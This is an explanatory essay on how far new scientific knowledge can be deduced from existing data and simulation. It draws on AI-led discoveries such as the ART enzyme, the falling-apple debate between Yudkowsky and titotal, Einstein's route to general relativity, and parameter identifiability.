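# Limits of deducing new scientific knowledge from existing data and simulation

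## What would it mean to learn something new without a new experiment?

Most scientific knowledge rests on measurement. Scientists also use *simulation*, a computer calculation of how a system behaves under assumed rules and starting conditions. There are now far more published measurements than any person can read, but AI systems can read them in bulk, analyse the data behind them and run many simulations. Whether a very capable AI system could reach new and trustworthy conclusions this way, without a new experiment, depends on the kind of conclusion and on what the existing measurements contain.

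In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a case that comes close to learning something new without a new experiment. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, searched existing DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. The search focused on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 Claude agents (copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks on their own) started with more than 200,000 known enzymes. In roughly 21 hours they narrowed these to some 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the 20 most promising. One agent, reading raw DNA sequence, flagged a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase. The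 pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which biologists also first noticed as an odd stretch of repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe the arrangement in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and name it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

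Anyone can check in the databases that the repeats lie beside the enzyme gene, so that claim needs no experiment. Anthropic's scientists did need laboratory work to show that infected cells copy the repeats into separate short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what ART is for. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who found the results very interesting but said that they demonstrate neither gene editing nor a mechanism. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, cites a blunter, widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his own unpublished research described the same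 finding. If so, at least one researcher already knew about ART, although it was new to the published record.

### Four kinds of new result

Some new results come from working out unexplored consequences of accepted laws. Mathematics is the purest case because, as King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, mathematicians establish claims by proof and not by physical experiment. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an example from physics, in which GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, helped researchers simplify expressions for the interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and find a general formula behind them. An OpenAI model then produced a proof, which the researchers confirmed analytically. This required no new collider experiment, because earlier experiments had already supported the underlying laws.

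Deducing a new result without a new experiment requires a correct derivation and laws that hold in the case at hand. The derivation can be very hard. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) gives the example of superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, which nobody can see directly in the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Experimenters found superconductivity in 1911, Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, and theorists explained the effect from quantum mechanics only in 1957.

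Other results are links between published findings. The classic example, which King recounts, is Don Swanson's 1986 work. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white as small blood vessels constrict, tend to have viscous blood. No paper connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome until Swanson did. Such a link holds only if both findings are true and fit together. For example, an effect on the blood of healthy volunteers may be too weak to help a patient.

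Improving the value of a known quantity is a more modest aim, and old data often suit it well. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that analysed archived data from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at CERN's LEP collider, which closed in 2000. Few working physicists still know the original teams' FORTRAN-era software, and deep learning methods developed since the collider closed may extract more information from the same collisions. Theory already defines the quantity, so the archive needs only enough recorded events and a good account of how the detector behaved.

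Finding a new law or mechanism requires the most from the data, because the data have to favour one explanation over its rivals. Old observations are sometimes enough. Johannes Kepler found that Mars moves on an ellipse by working through positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded years earlier. But the deciding measurement may be missing, as it was in a case that Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos*. They gave their AI system for analysing datasets, also called Kosmos, a table of the chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and asked which changes might explain why cooling protects the brain. Kosmos found more of several finished nucleotides (building blocks of RNA and DNA) and less of their precursors. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making nucleotides from scratch. However, the table held only the amount of each chemical, which depends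 on both how fast cells make it and how fast they use it. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion about fresh synthesis is not definitive.

ART belongs with the mechanisms because biologists care about the repeat array for the mechanism it may point to. The array itself is a feature of recorded sequences that, according to Anthropic, no catalogue listed.

### Hypotheses and reliable conclusions

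A *hypothesis* is a claim worth testing. A *reliable conclusion* is a claim well enough supported to act on without a further test. Reading and calculation produce hypotheses easily, and much of the dispute over AI and discovery comes from people confusing the two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined both in a sentence about ART quoted by Scripps News, in which he announced the discovery of a molecular machine that the company suspects could be a new gene-editing mechanism. Anyone can find the machine's parts in the databases. The gene editing is a hypothesis, as Amodei's word "suspect" indicates, though a reader of the headlines could easily miss that.

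Two systems that Jedlička describes show how such a gap usually closes, through laboratory experiments. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, read the literature and proposed two compounds, ripasudil and KL001, for a common form of age-related blindness. Google's Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. In both cases, some of the candidates then did well in vitro, in laboratory tests outside the body. These tests, rather than the reading, gave researchers reason to believe the proposals. They still could not reliably show whether the compounds would help patients, because many compounds that work in a dish fail in people. The leukaemia proposal also may not have been new. Derek Lowe, who writes on drug discovery for the journal *Science*, objected that researchers had already investigated the pathway that Co-Scientist's developers presented as a new suggestion.

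Mitchener and colleagues provide one rough measurement of how well an AI system's interpretations hold up before any laboratory work. They had expert scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts could reproduce 85.5% of the statements that came from data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those that came from the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation passed. The percentages and the total imply that 11 of 19 interpretations were judged accurate, so the figure could easily be off by twenty points. Kosmos's developers also ran the study themselves, and the check was lenient. A statement passed if the expert's own analysis gave the same result or if published work supported it, so an interpretation could pass and still be false.

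### How evidence changes a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how a hypothesis gains or loses support. The *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis $H$ before taking the data $D$ into account. The *likelihood* is the probability of getting those data if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)+P(D\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

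Yoon and colleagues suggest that the short RNAs direct the ART enzyme. In an example with invented numbers, a biologist gives this idea a prior probability of 10%. She thinks distinct short RNAs would turn up with probability 80% if the idea is right and 20% if the array does something else. The experiment finds the RNAs, so her posterior is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The evidence has roughly tripled the probability of the idea, but the idea is still more likely false than true. A colleague who starts from a prior of 50% and uses the same two likelihoods ends at 80%. Neither has made a mistake, but they would describe the same result very differently.

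An improbable finding may not change beliefs much. Krenn and Champion distinguish Shannon's surprisal, which grows as an observation becomes less probable, from Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the observation moves beliefs from prior to posterior. In the example, the observation had a probability of 26%, and therefore a surprisal of about 1.9 bits, but it moved the biologist's beliefs by only about 0.24 bits. An agent that searches databases for oddities is good at finding observations with high surprisal.

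When the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the posterior equals the prior, however much data of that kind anyone collects. Chemical amounts that recycling and fresh synthesis could produce equally well would not change the probability of either explanation of the mouse data. A better reasoner can calculate likelihoods more accurately, notice consequences that other people missed and think of new hypotheses, all of which may matter a great deal, but it cannot make two equal likelihoods differ. Repeating an analysis does not add evidence either, so if 950 agents study one dataset and agree, the dataset still counts only once.

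### Error, observation and experiment

The likelihood depends on the kinds of error in the measurements. *Random error* scatters readings around the true value, and averaging independent readings divides it by the square root of their number. *Systematic error* shifts every reading in the same direction. Suppose a laboratory balance reads 2 milligrams too high and its single readings scatter by 5 milligrams. Averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to about 0.5 milligrams, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.05, but both averages still include the 2-milligram systematic error.

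An analyst who has only the 10,000 readings cannot discover the offset, because every reading contains it. Finding it requires independent evidence, such as a measurement of a reference weight or readings from a second balance of a different design. Sometimes the archive includes that evidence. A new analysis of old collider data depends heavily on the calibration records for this reason, because better statistical methods alone can produce a value that is very precise and wrong.

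It also matters whether the data came from observation or experiment. An observation records what happens anyway, while an experiment includes an *intervention*, in which someone sets a variable from outside. In the mouse experiment, the researchers switched on nerve cells that lower body temperature, let one group of mice cool to about 22 °C and kept another at 36 °C. Both groups had the same nerve cells active, but only the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries than untreated mice, so the protection depends on the cooling. Someone who only watched mice cool by themselves would have seen the nerve activity and the cold arrive together, and could not have separated their effects.

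Existing data includes the results of a vast number of past interventions as well as observations. A later analyst can use all of these results but cannot choose the next intervention. King dates machines' ability to make that choice to 1990, when Jan Żytkow and colleagues first let an AI system control laboratory equipment. Earlier discovery programs had mostly analyzed existing data, whereas a system with instruments can choose the observation that would best distinguish between the remaining hypotheses.

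### From the world to a conclusion

Reaching a conclusion without a new experiment takes a series of steps. An instrument measures some part of the world, the measurement is published, a model (a set of equations, a simulation or a predictor fitted to data) connects the published record to a claim, and someone draws the conclusion. This process can fail in four ways.

The data may allow several answers, as the mouse data did. Statisticians then say the answer is not identifiable, meaning that data of the available kind could not single out one explanation.

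The scientific record may be wrong or too incomplete to use. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), an AI system tried to reconstruct how thirteen astrophysics papers from the journal *Nature* got from data to results. Eleven had at least one problem that allowed more than one interpretation of the steps. The sample is small and covers one field, but these were prominent papers, and the problems came from what they left out. The record can also contain fabrications. Jedlička cites "bixonimania", an invented disease that appeared in preprints under a nonexistent researcher's name and was later repeated by both AI systems and human researchers. Even when the record is sound, AI models may retrieve it inaccurately. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several AI agents to fetch viral sequences from NCBI Virus, a standard public database, and even the strongest models were not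 consistently accurate enough to build a dataset on. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave the agents a conventional program for the retrieval.

The simulation may be wrong, even when the physics is well understood. Krenn and two physicists used AI search to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, by calculation, be more sensitive than the designs people had produced. If one were built, it might encounter a source of noise that the calculation leaves out. Modellers use the term "model discrepancy" for the difference between a simulation at its best settings and the real system.

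The computation may also be too large to carry out. An exact quantum description of $n$ interacting particles with two states each can take $2^n$ numbers. That is about a thousand numbers for 10 particles, about $10^{15}$ for 50, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Even if scientists know the right equation, they then have to approximate, and every approximation brings back the risk that the simulation is wrong.

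## How much can be deduced from very little data?

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, made one of the boldest claims about how much can be deduced from little data. He imagined an ideal reasoner, a "Bayesian superintelligence", watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he wrote, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps one ranked below Newtonian mechanics. It might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

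Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with a short story. Astronomers on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars change brightness one after another, and each change carries one *bit*, a single yes-or-no value. After seven weeks the changes stop, leaving a grid of about four million bits. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals. The grids are pictures of objects in another universe, and by the fifth one, the physicists' theory of that universe predicts almost exactly what arrives. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently.

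Even in the story, the humans cannot settle everything by thought alone. After the first grid, two explanations remain: a projection from a five-dimensional space, and a cellular automaton, in which cells change according to fixed rules. A planet full of geniuses cannot choose between them in ten years, but the first 128 bits of the second grid clearly favor the five-dimensional space. After the third grid, the humans have to make a major revision to their physics. As one commenter pointed out, they are also reasoning from thousands of years of established science, not just from the grids.

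### Short programs and informative bits

Yudkowsky measures human science against Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the data arose. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets the prior weight

$$w(p)=2^{-\ell(p)}$$

so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data, and predicts the next observation from the remaining programs in proportion to their weights. The laws of physics take up little space when written as equations, so they start far ahead of long and contrived alternatives. Nobody can carry out the whole procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Yudkowsky uses it as a ceiling and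 argues that human scientists work far below it.

He accepts that data limit even this reasoner. On average, one bit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose the hypotheses predicting a 1 hold a share $q$ of the probability, and those predicting a 0 hold the rest. A 1 arrives with probability $q$ and eliminates $1-q$, while a 0 arrives with probability $1-q$ and eliminates $q$. The expected share eliminated is $2q(1-q)$, which is at most one half. A very surprising bit can eliminate more, but such bits are rare.

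Repeated halving narrows a set of hypotheses quickly. In another essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky notes that about 27 bits can single out one hypothesis among 100 million. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has more than seven million bits. Three frames would be plenty if every bit were informative, but Yudkowsky himself names two exceptions. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Most of the dispute over the apple is about how much of the video these exceptions cover.

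### What three frames leave open

The computational physicist who writes as titotal agrees in his reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), that the first frames would teach an ideal reasoner a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further across the image than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame, the reasoner can consider acceleration. After that, the amount it learns from each new frame falls quickly, because if twenty frames fit a constant acceleration, the twenty-first will probably fit it too.

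Three frames do not even test whether the acceleration is constant. A point that moves with constant acceleration $a$ has the position

$$x(t)=x_0+v_0t+\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

This equation has three unknowns (the starting position $x_0$, the starting speed $v_0$ and $a$), so it can fit any three measured positions exactly. The third frame lets the reasoner calculate an acceleration, but only a fourth could show that the formula is wrong.

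Many laws also produce the same fall. titotal suggests that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, that the ground might pull equally on everything, or that the pull might depend on a hidden property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about $10^{25}$ times as massive as the apple. Even a reasoner who assumed such a body could not check how its pull varies with distance. Over a one-metre fall, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law, a difference too small for any webcam to show. An influence that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space weakens with the square of distance. This is a reason to give the inverse-square law a higher prior, but the video does not strengthen that reason.

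titotal also considers two apples falling side by side. According to Newton they attract each other, but a viewer sees them fall in parallel, which on its face counts against the idea that masses attract. The attraction is far too weak to see, although titotal's published figures make it weaker than it is. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

$$F=\frac{Gm^2}{r^2}=\frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times0.1^2}{0.5^2}\approx2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

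Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of $2.7\times10^{-11}$ metres per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres (billionths of a metre) towards the other. titotal gives an acceleration of $2\times10^{-12}$ and a movement of a tenth of a nanometre, apparently because he did not divide the force by the mass. He also says the apples would take five days to meet in empty space, but they would take about 30 hours.

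The correction makes the effect about thirteen times larger but does not change his conclusion. If a pixel covers one millimetre, it is about 750,000 times as wide as the movement. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he used balls of up to about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

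General relativity is even harder to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are smaller than one part in a billion, and a slightly different value for the strength of gravity would account for them.

Commenters on both essays looked for more information in the spectrum of the light, which might reveal what the apple is made of, or the temperature of the lamp or star that lights it. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and many different spectra give the same three numbers.

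At the end of his essay, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's law of gravitation nor general relativity. A reasoner who became confident of either theory from those pictures would have been wrong about what produced them. One could reply that the artists copied real apples and grass, so the shapes and shadows may retain some traces of real physics, but a reasoner could deduce relativity from those traces only if they favoured it over its rivals.

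### A hypothesis or a conclusion?

titotal says plainly which claim he is attacking. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of the apple would give Newton's theory of gravity a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high one. His arguments against both are convincing. But Yudkowsky's sentence about the apple says only that relativity would be a hypothesis.

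In *Changing the Definition of Science* (2008), Yudkowsky spelled out the reasoner's steps. It sees that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It notices that these laws let distant masses act on each other directly, and looks for laws in which influences pass from place to place. This leads it to a universal speed limit, and finally to the thought that general relativity "might be worth testing". The chain ends in a hypothesis, but Yudkowsky introduces it as an example of reaching "correct conclusions" from enormously less data than a human scientist needs, so titotal's stronger reading has some basis in his own words.

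He does not refute the weaker claim, and one of his rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, supports it. Someone in a closed room cannot easily tell whether gravity is pulling on the room's contents or the room is accelerating upwards. Einstein built general relativity from that observation, so a reasoner who takes the spaceship explanation seriously already has one of the theory's central ideas.

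The problem with the weaker claim is that it depends little on the apple. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so if general relativity ranks high because its mathematics is simple, it ranked high before the reasoner saw anything. Some defenders of Yudkowsky think general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for a reasoner who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. titotal doubts this, because a reasoner with three pictures lacks the other physics that made relativity a natural step for Einstein.

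As an invented example, suppose the program for general relativity is 20 bits longer than the program for a simple constant pull. Relativity then starts with about a millionth of the other program's weight. If both fit the video equally well, that ratio stays the same whether the video has three frames or three million. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a theory that is short in one language may be longer in another. Plentiful data can outweigh that difference, but with three frames the choice of language may decide which theory ranks higher.

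Nobody has tested the claim. A commenter named Pearson suggested running a limited version of Solomonoff induction on three frames of a falling ball to see whether it produced general relativity. Yudkowsky replied that any AI capable of this would already be deadly unless someone had first solved the problem of making AI safe. Pearson answered that he had meant a restricted program, not a full AI, which seems a reasonable thing to ask for when testing a claim about the efficient use of data. Titotal's objections do not refute the claim as Yudkowsky worded it, but nobody could act on it without further evidence.

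### What Einstein had to work with

In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky presents Einstein as a real case of someone learning much from little data. He argues that Einstein had almost no data pointing to general relativity except an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein used only to check the finished theory. Einstein worked instead from what Yudkowsky calls the character of physical law, meaning features that known laws share, such as taking the same form for observers moving at different steady speeds. Someone who has learned those features from electricity and magnetism can rule out most candidate laws of gravity without further measurements of gravity.

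This account of the method is plausible, but Yudkowsky also wrote that Einstein completed his reasoning without making a mistake that he needed more evidence to correct. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes a less direct path. Einstein had his central idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907. By 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein spent the next two years defending a different set.

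The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments on *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein's 1913 theory gave too small a value for Mercury's unexplained motion, by a factor of about two, and that this was a main reason Einstein gave the theory up. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. In November 1915 Einstein presented four papers in four weeks. On 18 November he announced that his new equations explained Mercury's orbit, and on 25 November he presented their final form.

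Einstein had also made a wrong prediction about light. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight passing close to its edge by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The final theory gives about 1.75. The earlier calculation included the effect of gravity on time but left out the curvature of space, which contributes an equal amount. Astronomers travelled to eclipses in 1912 and 1914 to measure the bending, but rain stopped them in 1912, and war and cloud stopped them in 1914. A good measurement on either trip would have contradicted Einstein's published figure.

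The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which claims that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data and that the wait held up no real progress. The wait was three and a half years, from the final theory in November 1915 to the successful eclipse expeditions in May 1919. Eight years is the gap between the 1911 prediction and the eclipse, but that prediction was half the correct value, and an earlier test would have shown the error.

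Einstein had far more data than a webcam viewer does. Decades of experiments supported the theory of electromagnetism, and other experiments had shown that the measured speed of light does not depend on the Earth's motion. As Zahavy recounts, Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Newton's law of gravity had passed two centuries of astronomical checks. Einstein reached a new law mostly from measurements that other physicists also had. This is good evidence that a rich record can contain more than its readers have noticed, but it is very little evidence about what can be deduced from three frames of video.

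Arguing from one success is also a problem, because the success may have been luck. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky reasons that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the right equations when he first thought of them, or he could not have found them. A commenter objected that most theorists believe their theories and are wrong, so Einstein might be one of the few who happened to be right. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky concedes that people remember those who got there first, but he thinks there are too many possible theories for luck to explain repeated success.

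Matt Strassler, a physicist who writes the blog *Of Particular Significance*, describes how Gunnar Nordström developed his own theory of gravity in the same years as Einstein. Nordström's theory was mathematically consistent and incorporated special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers in steady motion. But it wrongly implied that the Sun does not bend light, and it shifted Mercury's orbit by about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction. General principles had greatly reduced the number of possible theories, but physicists needed measurements to choose between Nordström's and Einstein's. A language model trained only on texts from before 1915 might offer a fairer test of pure reasoning than the biography of one famous scientist who turned out to be right.

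### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers had already tried to explain Mercury's orbit by the method that had recently led to the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting away from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at that spot and found Neptune within one degree of it. But Le Verrier had placed the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30, and had estimated its mass at about twice the true value. A heavier planet further away would pull on Uranus in much the same way, so the data determined the direction much better than the distance or the mass.

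In 1859 Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit too. The point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury, but he found an extra 38 arcseconds a century that their pull did not explain. titotal uses Le Verrier's figure, which Simon Newcomb's later analysis raised to 43, the modern value. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but decades of searching never confirmed it.

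Le Verrier had, if anything, better grounds for his second inference than for his first, because Neptune had shown that the method could work. He could not tell from Mercury's orbit alone that this time the law of gravity was wrong, or how to change it. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This matched Mercury's orbit, because Hall had chosen the exponent to fit it, but it gave the wrong motion for the Moon.

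Zahavy uses the example of Vulcan to challenge the view that scientific discovery is a search for the shortest description of the data. He argues that Newton's laws left so little error to correct that a system built to compress data might well have added a planet before it considered curved geometry. This is a serious problem for any system that improves a theory in small steps, because Einstein's work became more complicated for years before it became simpler. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would avoid the problem because it considers every program from the start and would treat the failed searches for Vulcan as evidence against it, but no real system can consider every program.

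General relativity explained Mercury without a new planet or an adjustable number. It predicts that with each orbit the closest point moves by an extra angle of

$$\Delta\phi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

Here $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, $a$ is half the orbit's long axis, and $e$ measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. Astronomers knew all these values before 1915. For Mercury, the formula gives $5.0\times10^{-7}$ radians per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century.

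The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that this agreement already showed the theory to be correct, and that scientists insist on new observations mainly to guard against hindsight and cheating. The argument has force because the theory had no free parameter that Einstein could adjust to fit the data. But he had known the size of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit for years, and had dropped an earlier theory partly because it gave the wrong value, so the agreement was weaker evidence than a successful prediction of something unknown would have been. The agreement also depended on a long record of precise measurement. The unexplained shift is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and astronomers found it because observers had timed Mercury's passages across the Sun for more than a century.

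## When do the data fit more than one answer?

The motion of Uranus fitted more than one combination of distance and mass for Neptune. Distance and mass are *parameters* here, numbers in a model that scientists have to estimate from data. In many scientific problems, several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always lead to different probability distributions for the observations. If two sets of values lead to the same distribution, no analysis of those observations can distinguish them.

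*Structural non-identifiability* means that even unlimited noise-free data of the given kind would not single out one answer. When the actual data are too few or too noisy to do so, the problem is called *practical non-identifiability*. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines the practical kind using the confidence interval, the range of values that the data allow at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if its interval is infinite on at least one side but would become finite with enough extra measurements of the same quantities.

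Preston and colleagues discuss a function in which this can happen, $f=1+1/\theta$. Suppose an instrument gives $f=1.01$ with an error of 0.01. The parameter $\theta$ could then be 50 or any larger number. If 100 independent readings still average 1.01, the error falls to 0.001, and $\theta$ lies between about 91 and 111. Le Verrier's difficulty was also practical, since longer and more accurate observations of Uranus would have narrowed the possible distances.

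### Two unknowns that appear only as a product

A structural failure needs a different remedy. Suppose a detector counts the decays in a radioactive sample. The sample starts with $A$ decays per second, the detector registers a fraction $B$ of them, and the activity dies away at a rate $k$. The count rate at time $t$ is

$$y(t)=A\,B\,e^{-kt}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ln y=\ln(AB)-kt$, a straight line. Its slope gives $k$ and its value at $t=0$ gives the product $AB$, but the line doesn't determine $A$ and $B$ separately. For example, a sample with 1,000 decays per second and a detector that catches 20% of them produce the same counts as a sample with 500 decays per second and a detector that catches 40%. Both pairs start at 200 counts per second and match at every later time.

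In a complicated model nobody can see such a problem just by looking at the equations, so modellers use the *sensitivity matrix*. It has a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the predicted measurement changes as the parameter changes. For readings at times $t_1,\dots,t_n$ it is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}Be^{-kt_1}&Ae^{-kt_1}&-ABt_1e^{-kt_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots&\vdots\\ Be^{-kt_n}&Ae^{-kt_n}&-ABt_ne^{-kt_n}\end{pmatrix}$$

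The second column is just the first multiplied by $A/B$. The *rank* of a matrix is its number of independent columns, so this one has rank 2 although the model has three parameters. The missing rank corresponds to a direction in which the parameters can move without any effect on the predictions. Here the direction is $v=(A,-B,0)$, because in every row

$$A\cdot Be^{-kt}-B\cdot Ae^{-kt}=0$$

Moving along $v$ means raising $A$ by a small percentage and lowering $B$ by the same percentage. For larger changes, multiplying $A$ by any factor and dividing $B$ by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged.

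*Fisher information* measures how much a set of readings can reveal about the parameters. If each reading has a random error of size $\sigma$, the information matrix and the information about a direction $v$ are

$$\mathcal I=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}S^{\top}S,\qquad v^{\top}\mathcal I\,v=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Sv)_i^2$$

Every new reading adds a term to the sum. For $k$ and for the product $AB$ the terms are mostly positive, so the information grows roughly in proportion to $n$ and the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If 100 readings determine $AB$ to within 2%, then 10,000 readings over the same range of times determine it to within 0.2%. Along $(A,-B,0)$ every term is zero, so the total stays zero however many readings are taken. We can conclude only that $A$ is at least 200, because a detector cannot register more decays than occur.

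Every pair with the same product has the same likelihood, so two analysts with different priors about the detector will still disagree however many readings they take. Wieland and colleagues warn that a narrow prior can hide the problem, since the computer will return a definite value for $A$ that came from the prior, not the data. They accept such a prior only if it rests on real knowledge of the system.

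A different kind of measurement solves the problem. If someone puts a reference source of known activity in front of the detector, the count gives $B$, and $A$ follows. If a technician made and recorded this measurement ten years ago, an AI system that found the record could work out $A$ without a new one.

Fisher information is also limited, because it describes only small changes around one set of parameter values. Preston and colleagues mention the sum of two decaying exponentials, $e^{-\theta_1t}+e^{-\theta_2t}$. Swapping the two rates gives the same curve, so there are two separate solutions, but a check near either one doesn't detect the other. Wieland and colleagues also show cases in which Fisher information gives a finite interval for a parameter whose true interval is infinite. They prefer the *profile likelihood*, which involves fixing the parameter at a series of values, refitting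 all the others each time, and measuring how much worse the fit becomes. If the fit never gets worse, the failure is structural.

### Why astronomers could not weigh the Earth

Gravity offers a famous example of an unidentifiable product. A light body that orbits a mass $M$ at an average distance $a$ takes a time $T$ to go round, where

$$T^2=\frac{4\pi^2a^3}{GM}$$

and $G$ is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. An astronomer who measures $a$ and $T$ can calculate $GM$, but neither $G$ nor $M$. Adding more planets and moons does not help, because Newton's theory always multiplies $G$ by a mass when it predicts an acceleration. If $G$ were twice as large and every mass in the Solar System half as large, every orbit would be the same.

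Modern values still show the effect. Satellite tracking gives $GM$ for the Earth as $3.986004418\times10^{14}$ cubic metres per second squared, with an uncertainty of about two parts in a billion. The uncertainty in $G$ is roughly ten thousand times larger, at about 22 parts in a million, so dividing $GM$ by $G$ gives the Earth's mass in kilograms only to about 22 parts in a million. Ratios of masses do not have this problem, because $G$ cancels. Dividing the Sun's $GM$ by the Earth's shows that the Sun is about 332,946 times as massive as the Earth.

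Isaac Newton tried to overcome the difficulty with background knowledge. Rocks at the surface are denser than water, and he expected the interior to be denser still, so he guessed in the *Principia* that the Earth as a whole is five or six times as dense as water. The true figure is about 5.5. A very capable reasoner might make many such excellent guesses, but Newton's was still a hypothesis, because the orbits would have looked the same if the Earth had been three or ten times as dense as water.

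Cavendish's 1798 experiment made it possible to separate $G$ from the attracting mass because he could weigh his lead balls against standard weights. When he measured their pull, $G$ was the only unknown. (He presented the result as the density of the Earth, and physicists later restated it as a value of $G$.) Another century of planetary observations, however accurate, could not have separated the two.

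Falling bodies near the ground leave a different combination undetermined, which matters for the dispute over the falling apple. Suppose gravity weakens as the distance from the Earth's centre to the power $p$, and let $R$ be the Earth's radius. At a height $h$ the acceleration is

$$g(h)=g_0\left(1+\frac hR\right)^{-p}\approx g_0\left(1-\frac{p}{R}h+\frac{p(p+1)}{2R^2}h^2\right)$$

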